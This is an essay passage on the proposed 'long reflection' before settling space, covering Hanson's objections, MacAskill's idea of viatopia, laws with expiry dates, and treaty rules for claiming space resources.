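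Ord suggests that the long reflection last centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested "perhaps" a million years. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, mentioned tens of thousands of years (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). The agenda's example of a decision that might justify such a period is attempting to spread to the stars. Even a million years' delay would put only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

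Hanson attacks the whole idea in Overcoming Bias' *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. He observes that ordinary life is full of irreversible change, because many small local choices push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to changes that would take enormous effort to reverse. The modern city and the decline of village life, for example, did not come from single decisions that a wise council could have postponed. To prevent such changes for centuries, an authority would need far more power than it takes to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Ord hopes to manage with a bare minimum of binding international rules, but Hanson thinks this authority would amount to a "world government".

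He also doubts that the reflection would end. People who had grown up in a static world of debate might come to think it the proper way to live. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could block the attempt, and the pause could go on forever. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, an essay on which Hanson draws, adds that people may be unable to remove existential risks without making momentous, irreversible decisions, such as setting up a global authority. The EA Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* reports the resulting objection that if making the world safer nearly always closes some moral options, treating safety and reflection as separate stages may be a mistake.

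The earlier formula can include the risk that a pause becomes permanent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that whoever enforces the pause never lifts it. If waiting raises the chance of good use from 10% to 12%, all other risks together would have to stay below about 7% for the pause to be worthwhile. This calculation treats a permanent pause as worthless, which is nearly right on a linear view. On a bounded view, a happy society that never left home might already have most of what matters, and some environmentalists would welcome that outcome.

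In an online discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one defender grants that the pause might never end but thinks the alternatives are worse, including destruction by AI and a society of simulated workers whose values competition has changed beyond recognition. He adds that most of human history was very static by modern standards, so people may be well suited to a static world. Hanson replies that he would prefer even an unrestrained society of simulated workers to an eternal reflection, and that he doubts the rules people adopted after reflecting would improve matters. The two sides therefore disagree about values as well as about what is feasible. Another participant argues that if the most important decisions about AI will be over within a century or two, a reflection that takes many centuries may finish too late to affect them.

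Hanson's objection is strongest against a pause on every irreversible change. A pause on settling other galaxies would be much narrower, and people could still change their cities, customs and governments during it. It might also be fairly easy to police at first. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, launching one fusion-powered probe would take about three years of the world's present energy supply, which would be hard to hide. But slower ships need far less energy, and the fast launches would become easy once anyone had a swarm of collectors around the Sun. Hanson's work on the settlement race suggests that the authorities could overtake illegal settlers only while the economy at home was still growing quickly.

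A narrow pause would still need an enforcer that nobody could defy, and a single escape might defeat it. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes how two countries could make a treaty binding by building their military and police machines to obey it and letting each other verify them. The same machines could keep a ban in force long after everyone stopped wanting it, which is one way lock-in could happen.

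### A waystation and an expiry date

MacAskill, who used to promote the long reflection with Ord, now treats it as one possible form of viatopia, the condition from which a society could steer itself to a near-best outcome. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares viatopia to high ground, which lost travellers have good reason to climb for the view even if they don't know where they are going.

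MacAskill contrasts this with two other ways of planning. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim straight for it, and their choices have usually appalled later generations. "Protopians", a term from the writer Kevin Kelly, deal with the most urgent problem and then move on to the next. MacAskill has some sympathy with protopians, but thinks their approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once, as he expects when AI becomes far more capable than people. They couldn't use it to decide, for example, whether to hurry towards abundance or slow down to become wiser.

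His provisional list of what a viatopia needs begins with things that would be useful whatever people later decided to do, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging debates so that better arguments tend to win.

People can pursue these aims without halting everything else, so viatopia avoids much of Hanson's criticism, but not all of it. MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep options open, but he also wants it to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures. These goals conflict, because a structure that nobody can overturn rules out the alternatives to it. The idea also gives little help in deciding when to stop waiting, since nearly everyone could agree that wealth and good debate are useful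 and still disagree about whether it was time to convert a galaxy.

An expiry date is a more definite way to limit the danger. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years, because he thought the earth belonged to the living. Since digital minds might think much faster than humans, laws and institutions could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

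The method has worked at least once. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks this approach is especially suitable for deciding how to use space, because nobody yet knows enough to decide well.

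An expiry date changes who wins when people can't agree. Supporters of a permanent ban can keep it by blocking its repeal, whereas a temporary ban ends if those who want to settle block its renewal. Suppose a ban must be renewed every 20 years and each vote has a 95% chance of renewing it. It will last 400 years on average, with about an 8% chance of lasting 1,000. Temporary bans could therefore give people a few centuries to think, but they are very unlikely to provide the 10,000 years or more that some supporters of the long reflection want. A few centuries may be enough if most of what people can learn comes early.

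### Rules for claiming space

The main existing rule, Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, forbids countries to appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by occupying it or by any other means. It doesn't mention extracted material. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell the space resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Signatories of the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles led by the United States, hold that extraction is not in itself appropriation.

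Critics could reply that a company which mined an entire asteroid would in effect have appropriated it. Forethought says it is unclear which private uses would break the treaty, and describes the American position on private extraction as very permissive. The distinction between owning a celestial body and owning what is extracted from it makes some sense for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but it would mean very little to someone who planned to turn half of Mercury into solar collectors.

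Forethought gives two reasons to restrict large claims to space resources before anyone can make them. A country or company that captured most of the Sun's energy output could outgrow all its rivals without using force. And since nearly all resources lie outside the solar system, whoever divides them could shape the future for a very long time. The restrictions could be bans on certain uses, a requirement for international approval, or "if–then" agreements that take effect only when, say, the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

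As of late 2026, no treaty sets rules for dividing other star systems; there are only proposals. Letting the first to arrive keep what they found would encourage the settlement race. An auction would favour whoever was rich at the time, though governments could share out the proceeds. An equal division among everyone now alive would give each person two to three galaxies but leave nothing for people born later. Many owners might also sell their shares for very little before understanding their value. Any of these rules could assign ownership early but delay use of the resources until a later date.

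Governments might find it easier to agree on how to divide space resources while none of them knows who will be ahead. Forethought says the obstacle is that they don't take the subject seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years. It therefore suggests adding short clauses to new space laws and treaties. One clause might require international agreement before any journey beyond the solar system or any claim to resources there. Another might allow such journeys only for verified scientific purposes. Governments would lose nothing today by accepting these clauses, so they might put up little resistance. But a government's agreement to give up something that seems worthless is weak evidence that it would keep its word once it could have a billion times more energy than its rivals.
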